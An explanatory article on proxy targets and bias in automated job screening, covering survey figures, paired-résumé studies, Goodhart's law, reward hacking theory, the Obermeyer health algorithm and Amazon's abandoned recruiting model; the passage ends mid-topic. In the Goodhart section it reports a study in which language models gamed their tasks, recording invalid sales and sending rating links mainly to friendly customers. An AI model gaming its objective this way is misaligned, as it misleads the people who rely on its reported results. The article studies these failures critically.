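# Proxy objectives and biased filtering in automated candidate screening

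## How automated candidate screening works

Automated candidate screening is the use of software to score, rank, reject or advance job applicants. Any software that does this is a screening agent, whether it is a keyword filter or a language model, and whether or not a person approves each decision. Employers use it mainly because they receive more applications than recruiters can read. Goldman Sachs received 315,126 applications for its 2024 internship, and McKinsey received more than a million applications that year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025). The software selects which applicants a person will see by measurable features, such as keywords or resemblance to past hires, which never quite match what the employer wants. This mismatch can exclude whole groups of people without anyone intending or noticing it.

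### From advertisement to offer

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides recruiting into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. A hypothetical applicant illustrates where software is used. She ran an office for nine years, spent the last eight months nursing a parent, and now wants an administrator's job.

A hiring manager first writes a job description or, more often, reuses an old one. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey of more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. For "middle-skills" jobs, roughly those that need training but not a four-year degree, 72% of employers kept the existing posting or changed it only slightly. Requirements accumulate this way over the years, giving the software more to check.

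The next stage is sourcing, in which a recruiter either advertises the job and waits for applications or searches for suitable people and approaches them. When the recruiter searches, software selects candidates before anyone has applied. The recruiter sees only the profiles that the search returns, and a person missing from the results may never hear of the job.

When the office manager answers the advertisement, her application goes into an applicant tracking system, which manages each applicant's progress. It often also goes into a recruiting management system, which can score candidates automatically. Fuller and colleagues describe two passes. A filter first removes applications that lack a required item, such as a licence or a degree, or that contain a disqualifying one, such as a criminal conviction. The software then ranks the rest on attributes like years of experience and the presence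 of keywords. Among employers with such software, 48% filtered middle-skills candidates on employment gaps longer than six months. At those employers, the filter removes her application and no recruiter learns about the nine years. Elsewhere, she may pass the filter but rank four-hundredth, well below the point where the recruiter stops reading, and so be passed over without a formal rejection.

In the same research, 78% of business leaders estimated that these filters eliminated at least half of their middle-skills candidates.

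Some employers now use software in interviews too. In the arrangement the World Economic Forum article promotes, a conversational AI interviews every applicant and only the top performers go on to meet a person. A hiring manager then usually chooses who gets the offer from the remaining candidates. Screening remains the most important stage for exclusion; the Brookings Institution's *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes it as "the major filter through which applicants increasingly must pass."

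### Three kinds of screener

The simplest screener is a set of rules. Someone at the employer sets requirements such as a bachelor's degree, three years' experience and no long gaps, and the software applies them to everyone. The rules save the recruiter time by cutting the pile to a manageable size, but they don't estimate who would do the job well. If they require a civilian certificate, a veteran who has the right skills but no certificate fails just as someone with no skills does. Of the employers Fuller and colleagues asked, 88% said that their process screened out qualified high-skills candidates who did not match the job description exactly, and 94% said so of middle-skills candidates.

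In the second kind, an algorithm learns the rules from data instead of people writing them by hand. As the Brookings Institution brief explains, the developer of a résumé scorer collects the résumés of current employees and a record of how each one performed, such as their sales numbers. That record is the label, the past outcome that the model learns to predict. The algorithm finds which résumé terms go with good labels and gives each a weight, and the finished model adds up the weights for every new applicant. Other models use different data. The company Pymetrics, for example, had applicants play custom-built games and scored them on traits like "decisiveness" from their play. Whether it uses résumés or games, the model is optimised to predict the label accurately, so its scores depend on what the label recorded. Amazon abandoned a model that had learned to penalise résumés containing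 the word "women's".

Language models are the third kind, and they need no hiring records from the employer. A recruiter supplies a job posting, an application and an instruction. The instruction can be very short. For an experiment in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether the candidate should get a phone screen. Commercial products give more structure. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues) mentions a feature from the recruiting-software firm Greenhouse that scores applicants against required and "nice-to-have" qualifications.

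When a recruiter asks a language model for the best candidates, it is harder to tell what the model optimises than it is with a rule, which someone can read in a settings menu. The employer has not fitted the model to any hiring outcome. Which candidates it ranks as "best" depends partly on the instruction, partly on the text its developer trained it on, and partly on post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions and norms.

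### What a recruiting agent does unaided

Employers can now hand a series of hiring steps to an agent built on a language model, such as LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant. LinkedIn piloted it in October 2024 and made it generally available in September 2025, ERE Weekly reported. According to ZenML's *Building an Enterprise-Grade AI Agent for Recruiting at Scale*, it consists of smaller agents for intake, sourcing, evaluation, outreach, screening and learning. One part of the system draws up a plan and another carries it out. The agent can review thousands of candidates overnight, while recruiters decide whom to contact and whom to hire, according to Cobazpost's *How LinkedIn Built AI Powered Hiring* (2025), a repost of a ByteByteGo newsletter article. HR Brew's *LinkedIn's first agent, Hiring Assistant, expands availability globally after first year* (2025) reports that it can also ask candidates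 basic screening questions about competency, location and the right to work while the recruiter is away.

Recruiters who use LinkedIn's AI agent still make the final decision, but they choose from a list that the agent has drawn up. LinkedIn's vice president of product told SHRM, in *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks*, that hirers would stay "in the loop". LinkedIn reported that recruiters in its pilot viewed 62% fewer profiles for each message that a candidate accepted, a figure that ERE Weekly repeated with a warning that nobody had independently verified it. LinkedIn presents this as a gain in efficiency, and it may be, but it also means that a person looks at far fewer candidates for each one who responds.

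The agent's criteria can also change. LinkedIn's Mark Lobosco told the newsletter that the product improves with use because it learns the recruiter's preferences and "the company hiring patterns". If those patterns were lopsided, the agent will probably reproduce the imbalance.

Software can shape the outcome even where a recruiter reads every application. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025. The recruiters felt they had final authority, but generative AI had often defined the qualifications for the job, drafted the rubric for judging interviews, and summarised what the candidates said. The researchers sought out recruiters who already used such tools, so the interviews show how the influence works but not how common it is.

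### How many employers screen this way

Articles on hiring often state that 90% of employers use software to filter or rank applicants. Castleman and colleagues qualify the number with "allegedly" and cite a World Economic Forum article, which names no source for it. The wording probably comes from *Hidden Workers*. According to its summary, 94% of surveyed employers use a recruiting management system to "filter or rank" candidates for middle-skills jobs, and 92% do so for high-skills jobs.

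However, only 63% of the employers had such a system, according to a later section of the same document. The 94% and 92% must therefore be shares of that 63%, or a little under 60% of all surveyed employers. The share with the software ranged from 54% in Germany and 58% in Britain to 75% in the United States, and was 69% among organisations with more than 1,000 workers. The survey dates from January and February 2020, so it does not cover language models, which employers took up later, and its figures are too old to use as current ones.

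The World Economic Forum article adds that about 88% of companies use some form of AI for initial screening, again without a source. In *Hidden Workers*, 88% is the share of employers who said their process screened out qualified high-skills candidates. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason not to rely on the article's figure.

*Hidden Workers* cites research by the company Jobscan that 99% of Fortune 500 firms use an applicant tracking system. Gao and colleagues write that virtually all of these firms use screening software from Workday, which is defending a class action over alleged discrimination. But a company can have a tracking system without ever turning on automatic rejection, so these figures don't show the number that would matter most to applicants, the share of applications that software rejects before a person has looked at them.

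### Proxy objectives and proxy features

An employer wants someone who will do the job well, but no database records this directly. The screener therefore needs a target, a measurable quantity for it to maximise, which its makers build in or its users specify. The target is a proxy objective when it stands in for what the employer wants but can differ from it. The Brookings Institution brief gives performance reviews as an example. They are easy to collect, but they are a manager's subjective opinion, and a model that predicts biased reviews perfectly will fully reproduce their bias.

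The experiment in the World Economic Forum article has the same weakness. Of the candidates who passed an AI interview, 53.12% succeeded in the human interview that followed, compared with 28.57% of those who came through résumé screening. This shows that the AI interview is better at finding people whom human interviewers like, but not whether those people do better work.

A proxy feature is information about an applicant that reveals or correlates with a protected trait, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. The brief's example is lacrosse. Having played a team sport may have some real connection with working well in a team, but lacrosse players in the United States tend to be affluent white men, so a model that rewards the word "lacrosse" may favour that group.

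The two are easy to confuse because "proxy" can mean either what the system aims at or what goes into it. They need different fixes. If the model learns to predict biased reviews, deleting "lacrosse" from every résumé won't correct that bias. Replacing the reviews with sales figures changes what the model predicts, but lacrosse remains in its inputs. A single item can also be both kinds of proxy. An employer who requires a degree uses it as a stand-in for skill, but the degree also carries information about race wherever graduation rates differ between racial groups.

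### Two forms of discrimination

American law distinguishes two ways in which a screener can discriminate.

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected trait. An employer has engaged in it if its software scores the same résumé lower under a woman's name, regardless of what anyone intended.

Disparate impact arises when a neutral-looking practice rejects one group at a substantially higher rate without adequate justification. Rejecting applicants with employment gaps would be an example if it excluded many more women than men and the gaps had little to do with how well someone would do the job.

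### Paired résumés and the human baseline

Researchers look for disparate treatment with the paired-résumé test. They submit applications that are identical except for a signal of a protected trait, usually a name, and compare the decisions. The callback gap is the percentage-point difference between two groups in the share of applicants advanced to an interview. Because the qualifications match, a gap too large to be due to chance must come from the signal. But matching the résumés also means the test misses much disparate impact. If both résumés in a pair have an eight-month employment gap, a rule against such gaps rejects both, and the test records equal treatment.

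Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known study of this kind in 2004. They sent fictitious résumés in response to job ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers, as the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) recounts. Résumés with distinctively white names like Emily and Greg drew 50% more callbacks than equivalent ones with distinctively Black names like Lakisha and Jamal. Gao and colleagues report a callback rate of 6.5% for Black names, about 3.2 percentage points lower than for white names.

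In a larger successor study, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American employers. They sampled up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and aimed to send each job four pairs of applications, with one white name and one Black name in each pair. Sex, age, schooling and work history varied at random, so they compared averages over thousands of applications rather than otherwise identical applicants. Within 30 days, employers tried to reach 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names by phone, email or text.

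Kline and colleagues report an average gap of 2.1 points. Some later work gives it as 1.6, including a paper by Gao and colleagues, who describe their figure as the gap within employers and occupations. In the original paper, 1.6 is the gap for one reference group in a more detailed model and also an estimate of how much the gap varies between firms, but not the average. The choice of figure affects how software compares with people. The oldest language model that Gao's team tested had a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white names, which is larger than the human gap if that is 1.6 and about the same if it is 2.1.

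The same gap can also look very different in points and in percentages. The 2.1-point gap here is about 9% of the contact rate for Black names, far below the 50% reported in 2004, mostly because these employers contacted many more applicants overall. The contact rate for Black names (23.0%) was 0.92 times the rate for white names (25.1%). Under the four-fifths rule, a rough American test for disparate impact, only a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. An employer could pass that test and still treat applicants differently by race.

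Companies varied widely around this average. The fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of all the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, using a method that should wrongly flag about one of them. The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, but only because firms that favoured men offset firms that favoured women.

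"Human baseline" is a slightly loose name for this, since the applications went in through company websites and 83 of the 108 firms used an outside provider's hiring platform. However, the choice of platform accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between firms in racial gaps, based on the standard deviations in the paper's tables (the figure in the text is 0.1%, which looks like a misplaced decimal point). Where an employer required a personality test or other assessment, the researchers filled in answers that would pass. Nearly the whole racial gap was in voicemails, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that most of the difference arose after the software had let the application through, when somebody decided whom to call.

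## Choosing what the agent should look for

Software can rank applicants only by something it can compute, so somebody first has to define "the best candidate" as a number. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) illustrates this with police recruitment. A hiring manager may be happy to look for "good workers", but the people building a model have to choose an outcome for it to predict, or combine several into a weighted "productivity index". An index that rewards arrests would favour different recruits from one that penalises complaints from the public.

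If a recruiter asks a language model for the best candidates without saying what to look for, nobody at the employer has chosen or checked what "best" means.

### The usual targets

The table compares six common choices. Its last column gives likely effects, not measured ones.

| Target | What it records | What it omits | Whom it tends to penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter's past decision | Whom a recruiter advanced | How anyone later performed | Applicants unlike those whom past recruiters favoured |
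| Passing the interview | Whether interviewers approved | Work that an interview does not test | People with a stammer, an unfamiliar accent or little interview practice |
| Manager ratings | A manager's opinion | Work the manager does not see | Groups that managers underrate |
| Tenure | How long someone stayed | The quality of the work and the reason for leaving | People who left because of illness, caring duties or a hostile workplace |
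| Sales | Revenue credited to a person | Help given to colleagues, and luck | People with poorer territories or shorter hours |
| Speed of filling the post | Days until someone accepts | Everything about how the hire turns out | People who need a visa, a long notice period or an adjustment for a disability |

The same person can rank very differently depending on the target. The office manager from the earlier example stayed nine years in one job and then spent eight months nursing a parent. She would probably score high on a model that predicts tenure and low on one that copies the decisions of recruiters who dislike employment gaps.

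An employer can also draw several targets from one set of records. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) used a single firm's application and hiring records to predict whom its recruiters would pick for interview and, separately, who was likely to be hired. Neither outcome measures job performance. *FairTargetSim* (2024) is a simulator that teaches people about the choice of target by letting them define a "good" employee through different weightings of cognitive tests. In one demonstration, American candidates had a median score of about 0.57 under one definition and 0.63 under another. An employer makes the same choice when it decides how much weight to give managers' judgements, years to promotion, tenure and sales.

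*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes two ways a target can disadvantage a group. The target may correlate with a protected trait, or the employer may measure it less accurately for some groups than for others. Sales figures could have both problems. If a firm gives women the poorer territories, their figures will be lower than men's and will understate how well they sell.

### How employers settle on a target

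Convenience seems to have a large influence on what the agent looks for. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a study of companies that sell hiring software, notes that many employers keep no comprehensive, accessible data on how their staff perform. A developer may therefore have to build the model on whatever data the client has. A keyword filter's criteria often come from whoever wrote the last job advertisement, since most employers in the *Hidden Workers* survey reused old postings with little change.

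*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) reports a two-year study of developers building a hiring model at a large international organisation. The developers first wanted to keep the organisation's hiring experts "out the loop" and learn from the data alone, but they ended up alternating between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it. The study covered the whole system, not just its target, but the finding makes it doubtful that an employer can leave the definition of a good hire to the data.

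*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists about how they choose what to predict and whether they ever felt unsure of the choice. "Bricolage" means building from whatever is at hand. The term also fits hiring vendors, though the interviewees worked in education and health care. None of these studies establishes how often employers choose ratings over tenure or sales.

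### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which can occur in hiring.

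In the **regressional** form, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Applicants with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky, so on average they turn out worse than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, calls it the easiest form to beat, because a statistician can discount high scores by the right amount. But if every applicant's score is equally noisy, the discount gives the employer more realistic expectations without changing the order of applicants or the shortlist.

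An **extremal** failure occurs when selection pushes the measure into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose that, among staff with one to five years' experience, those with more experience do better work. A model that extends this pattern to applicants with 30 years' experience relies on a relationship that nobody has observed.

A measure can fail for a **causal** reason when the employer acts on it directly. For example, if the employer starts paying people to stay, tenure becomes a worse sign of whether they suit the job.

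**Adversarial** problems arise when other parties respond to the measure for their own ends, as when applicants copy keywords from the advertisement into their résumés. An agent that can act as well as rank may also find shortcuts. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models eight tasks that they could score well on by doing something their users did not intend. In one, a model short of its sales quota could record invalid sales. In another, a customer-service model could send the rating link mainly to friendly customers. Every frontier model they tested took such shortcuts in most of the eight settings, and in four pairs of open models, training in reasoning raised the rate by 32% to 170%. None of the tasks involved recruitment, and developers have since released newer models, but an agent told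 to fill posts quickly could take similar shortcuts, such as closing an advertisement as soon as one adequate person applies.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage from Goodhart's law depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extreme. When very large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure ever higher can stop helping the goal or even harm it. A hiring score would have this problem if a few applicants could inflate their scores enormously, because those applicants would fill the top of the list.

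### A fixed bias under tighter selection

Random noise affects everyone alike. A small worked example shows what happens when a target also undervalues one group.

In this example, groups A and B are the same size. Merit in each group follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the groups are equally good. The target is merit plus independent standard normal noise, minus 0.5 for members of group B. Within each group, the target has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and its mean is 0 for group A and −0.5 for group B.

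The employer selects everyone above a cut-off c. The selection rate is 1 − Φ(c/√2) for group A and 1 − Φ((c + 0.5)/√2) for group B, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The employer sets c so that the average of the two rates equals the share of applicants it wants.

| Share selected | Cut-off | Rate for group A | Rate for group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
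| 50% | −0.25 | 57.0% | 43.0% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 1.59 | 13.0% | 7.0% | 0.53 |
| 1% | 3.09 | 1.44% | 0.56% | 0.39 |

The bias is 0.5 in every row, but it does more harm as the share of applicants selected shrinks. A bell curve thins out increasingly fast towards its edge, so the same half-point shift removes a larger fraction of the people who would have cleared a high cut-off than a low one. A vendor that tested this score by passing the top half of applicants would find an impact ratio just below the four-fifths threshold. An employer that used the same score to pick one applicant in a hundred would select members of group B at well under half the rate of group A.

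The employer would hardly notice the bias from the quality of its hires. At 1% selection, the people it picks have an average merit of 1.86, against 1.88 with the same noise but no bias. Those selected from group B average 2.02, against 1.79 for group A, because they had to meet a higher standard. The employer therefore has little commercial reason to look for the problem.

These numbers depend on scores following a bell curve. If the number of candidates fell more slowly at high scores, the impact ratio could level off or even rise again as selection became stricter.

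### Hackable and incomplete targets

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, where the true goal favours π′ but the proxy favours π. In symbols, J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ is the expected value according to the true goal and J₂ is the expected value according to the proxy.

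One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. A target that counts only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, because it never scores a worse result above a better one. A target that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

Suppose a shortlist's value is the sum of its members' merits, and the target is the sum of their scores. If the target ranks even one weaker applicant above a stronger one, it will also misrank two shortlists that differ only in which of the two they include. An unhackable target must therefore never rank a weaker applicant above a stronger one, which any real hiring measure is unlikely to achieve.

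The general theorem is stricter. When software can choose among all possible behaviours, including random mixtures of them, a useful target is unhackable only if it ranks every behaviour exactly as the true goal does. With a finite set of options, imperfect but unhackable targets always exist, but finding one requires knowing the true ranking. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

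*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that is more useful to an employer. It considers only targets that correlate with the true goal under an existing practice, and it calls such a target hackable if fully optimising it would produce a worse result than that practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict. In hiring, the existing practice would be whatever the recruiters currently do. An employer can assume that the target puts some candidates in the wrong order, so it learns more by investigating whether the screener does worse than its recruiters did.

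Targets can also fail by leaving out things that matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and gives a machine a target that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine eventually has to take from the omitted attributes to improve the others. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. In the paper's example, a content platform values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but optimises only the first two. The total value it gets from all four rises for a while, levels off and then falls.

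They also prove when this loss has no limit. Extreme changes in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, for example because each attribute brings diminishing benefits as it grows. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

Hiring only partly meets these assumptions. Employers value more than they measure, and places are limited, but a screener chooses among existing people and cannot turn one applicant's patience into sales ability. Selecting for sales ability leaves patience near the average if the two are unrelated among applicants, and raises it if they go together. An omitted quality declines only where it conflicts with the target, and a minimum requirement can limit the decline. The theorem therefore does not prove that an incomplete hiring target ends in disaster. It applies better when an agent also writes the advertisements and decides where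 to look for people, because the agent can then change who applies.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either holding the omitted attributes constant or regularly revising the target to cover whatever matters most at the time. In their model, revision works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react. This condition is hard to meet in recruitment, where software can screen thousands of applicants overnight but a bad hire may take a year to become apparent.

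### Predicting cost instead of illness

The clearest measured case of a wrong target comes from health care. American health systems use software to find patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product at a large academic hospital. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 and included the software's inputs, scores and the outcome it predicted, which outside researchers rarely see.

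The programme was for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted medical costs. This looked reasonable, since sicker people generally need more care. The software did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median risk score, later medical costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

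At the 97th percentile of risk, the cut-off for automatic enrolment, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and the software treated this lower spending as lower need. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in spending, including difficulty in getting to appointments, discrimination and lower trust in the health system.

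The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in their label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0% when the label was avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat less accurate at predicting spending, as its highest-risk patients accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% under the total-cost model.

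The study's best-known result, a rise in the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The increase from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what an organisation can gain by changing only the target.

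Doctors who reviewed the software's suggestions corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of risk scores. Changing the target reduced the bias more. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers taught, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

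An employer that predicts manager ratings has the same problem if its managers underrate one group, and it will have more trouble detecting it. The researchers could count chronic conditions for every patient, but employers seldom have a second, better measure of their staff's work, and they have none for the people they rejected.

### Correcting the target or the decision

There are other remedies besides replacing a biased target. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) distinguish between what society wants, what a system's designer wants and what the system predicts. Society may value equal outcomes between groups as well as efficiency, while a private firm may not value equal outcomes and may even prefer to discriminate. They also divide the software into a predictive algorithm, which estimates an outcome, and a decision rule, which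 turns the estimates into choices.

They consider a public agency that shares society's aims but can only predict performance reviews, which it suspects are biased against a disadvantaged group. They conclude that the agency should train its model exactly as it would if it did not suspect bias, using every characteristic that helps prediction, including group membership. It should then set a different cut-off for the disadvantaged group. The reviews still contain information about who works well, and altering the model would waste some of it. In the worked example above, the agency would lower group B's cut-off by 0.5, which would bring the impact ratio to 1 and slightly raise the average merit of the people selected.

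To do this, the agency must know that the bias is 0.5, which it can't learn from the biased reviews alone. A single threshold also works only if the bias affects everyone in a group equally. If managers underrate mothers but not other women, a lower threshold for all women will help many who were not underrated and too few of the mothers who were. Most employers also can't adopt this remedy freely, because regulators prohibit them from using group membership as a hiring criterion. The health-care researchers, who included Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Rambachan's co-authors, had a better option because their data contained a more suitable outcome to predict.

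A private firm's aims may differ from society's. Letting a firm use more characteristics helps it predict performance but also gives it more ways to screen out a group it dislikes. Rambachan and colleagues argue that disclosure removes this trade-off. In their theoretical model, if firms must reveal their data, training procedure and decision rule, a regulator can let them use any predictive characteristic and discrimination falls to zero. The proof assumes that applicants with the same observed characteristics are equally productive on average in both groups, which is often disputed.

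In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) propose including more people's goals in the objective. An ordinary screener gives each applicant x a score, Σ wᵢfᵢ(x), and picks the k applicants with the highest scores. Each fᵢ is a feature of the applicant, and each wᵢ is a weight learned from past data. This serves managers and teams but leaves out regulators and applicants, who want a fair chance. The proposal therefore makes the four-fifths rule a constraint on whom the screener may pick. For the longer term, it adds a weighted sum of goals for diversity, creativity and retention.

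The proposal makes the employer's priorities visible, which a bare score does not. But it includes no test on hiring data, and the original difficulty remains, because creativity is about as hard to measure as "best" and somebody still has to choose the weights. The constraint changes who gets through but does not correct the score. In the worked example it would improve the average hire, because the score undervalues group B. If the groups really did differ in merit, the same constraint could lower the average, and the employer could not tell from the optimisation alone which case applied.

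### The accuracy defence

A developer may reply that there is nothing wrong with a model that accurately predicts a legitimate target. Employers are entitled to want people who sell, and a model that forecasts sales equally well for every group works as it should. If the forecasts still differ between groups, the causes may lie in schooling or the wider labour market, and a less accurate model would not remove them.

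This is a good defence when the target is what the employer wants and the employer measures it equally well for everyone. But the health-care software would have passed the same accuracy test. It predicted cost accurately for both races, and health systems have good reason to care about cost. Obermeyer and colleagues still conclude that accurate prediction of cost "necessarily means being racially biased on health". Better accuracy would not have helped, because the error was using cost to represent need.

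Total cost was a questionable target even on financial grounds. The researchers accept that saving money was part of the purpose of these programmes, but they cite evidence that the programmes do not reduce costs overall and mainly prevent acute crises that lead to very expensive care.

An employer that relies on this defence has to justify its target as well as its model, which relates to the legal test of whether a practice is job-related. If it predicts sales, the figures should reflect selling ability rather than the territories managers assigned. It should also have compared other targets, since, as *Problem Formulation and Fairness* points out, one of them may serve the business at least as well with less disparate impact. In the health-care experiments, all three models predicted one another's outcomes reasonably well, but the share of Black patients among those selected varied almost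 twofold. An employer that has tried only one target cannot know whether it has a similar choice.

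## Learning from past hiring decisions

An employer's past decisions are usually the easiest target to obtain because its applicant tracking system already records them. A model trained on those records learns to predict what the recruiters would have done. If the recruiters favoured men, the most accurate predictions will too, so improving the model's accuracy makes it reproduce their bias more closely.

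### Copying a selection panel

St George's Hospital Medical School in London automated its first sift of applicants long before machine learning was common in recruitment. A member of staff wrote the program, partly in the hope of making selection more consistent. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the AI Incident Database, recounts that he studied how the selection panel graded applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's. By 1982 the program made all the initial selections.

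The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, regardless of their academic record. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of the school's 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

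Although the programmer tuned the program by hand, he was trying to match past decisions, just as a learning algorithm trained on them would. The high correlation measured how closely he had copied the panel, including its prejudice, although it looked like proof of quality.

### From a difference in rates to exclusion

A small example shows why training favours the biased prediction. Suppose an employer considered 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same qualifications, and hired 40% of the men and 25% of the women. A developer trains a model on these decisions to estimate each applicant's probability of being hired. Training counts a hire as 1 and a rejection as 0, and minimises the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome.

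If the model cannot distinguish men from women, it does best by giving everyone the overall rate, 0.325, for an average error of 0.219. If it can distinguish them, which doesn't require a field for sex, it does better by scoring the men 0.40 and the women 0.25. This reduces the error to 0.214, an improvement of less than 3%, but the software is built to find such improvements.

The scores accurately describe past decisions, but the greater harm comes from ranking applicants by them. Suppose another 100 men and 100 women apply, again with the same qualifications, and the employer wants a shortlist of 65. At the old rates, recruiters would have chosen 40 men and 25 women. The ranked list puts all 100 men above every woman, so all 65 places go to men and the impact ratio drops from 0.63 to zero.

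Recruiters tended to prefer men but still chose some women. Software that ranks applicants by score turns that tendency into a rule. A lottery in which each applicant's chance equalled their score would keep the selection rates at 40% for men and 25% for women, but employers buy screening software to find the highest-ranked applicants.

Real applicants differ in their qualifications, so a strong woman can still outrank a weak man. In the example, a score of 0.40 means odds of 2 to 3, and a score of 0.25 means odds of 1 to 3, so being a woman halves the odds. If each year of experience raised the odds by 20%, a woman would need nearly four more years than a man to match his score.

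### Amazon's recruiting engine

The best-known case of a hiring model that favoured men comes from a Reuters investigation, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Five people familiar with Amazon's project described it to him on condition of anonymity.

Amazon had been building the software since 2014, with a team in Edinburgh that grew to around a dozen people. The team wanted a program that could search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. One source said the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the best five and hire those people. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. It trained the models on résumés that the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

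By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system treated men and women differently when rating candidates for software and other technical jobs. It marked a résumé down if it contained the word "women's", even in the name of a chess club, and gave lower scores to graduates of two women's colleges. It also gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants share, such as writing various kinds of code, and favoured verbs like "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

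Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms, but the sources said the models might still sort candidates in some other discriminatory way. The verbs suggest that this could easily have happened.

The project ended only partly because of bias. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the results were almost random. Executives lost hope, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It kept what one source called a "much-watered down version" for simple tasks such as removing duplicate profiles. Another source said that a new team would try again with a focus on diversity.

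Amazon declined to comment on the technical problems but said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". The sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they looked. Nobody has shown that a particular woman lost a job because of the tool, and the article does not give the size of the penalty.

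It also doesn't specify what the models learned to predict, which affects what the case proves. If they predicted who was hired, a shortage of women in the data would not by itself produce a penalty, because a model would not learn to mark down a small group that was hired at the same rate as everyone else. A penalty would then suggest that women had been hired less often than men with similar applications. But if the models scored résumés by their resemblance to those of past applicants, the male majority could have been enough to produce the penalty. The case shows that a model can learn to penalise women from a company's records, but it does not establish that Amazon's recruiters had discriminated.

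### Selective labels

An employer that trains its screening model on job performance, to avoid copying its recruiters' decisions, has performance records only for the people it hired. Because of this gap, known as the selective labels problem, the employer cannot use the records to identify applicants it wrongly rejected.

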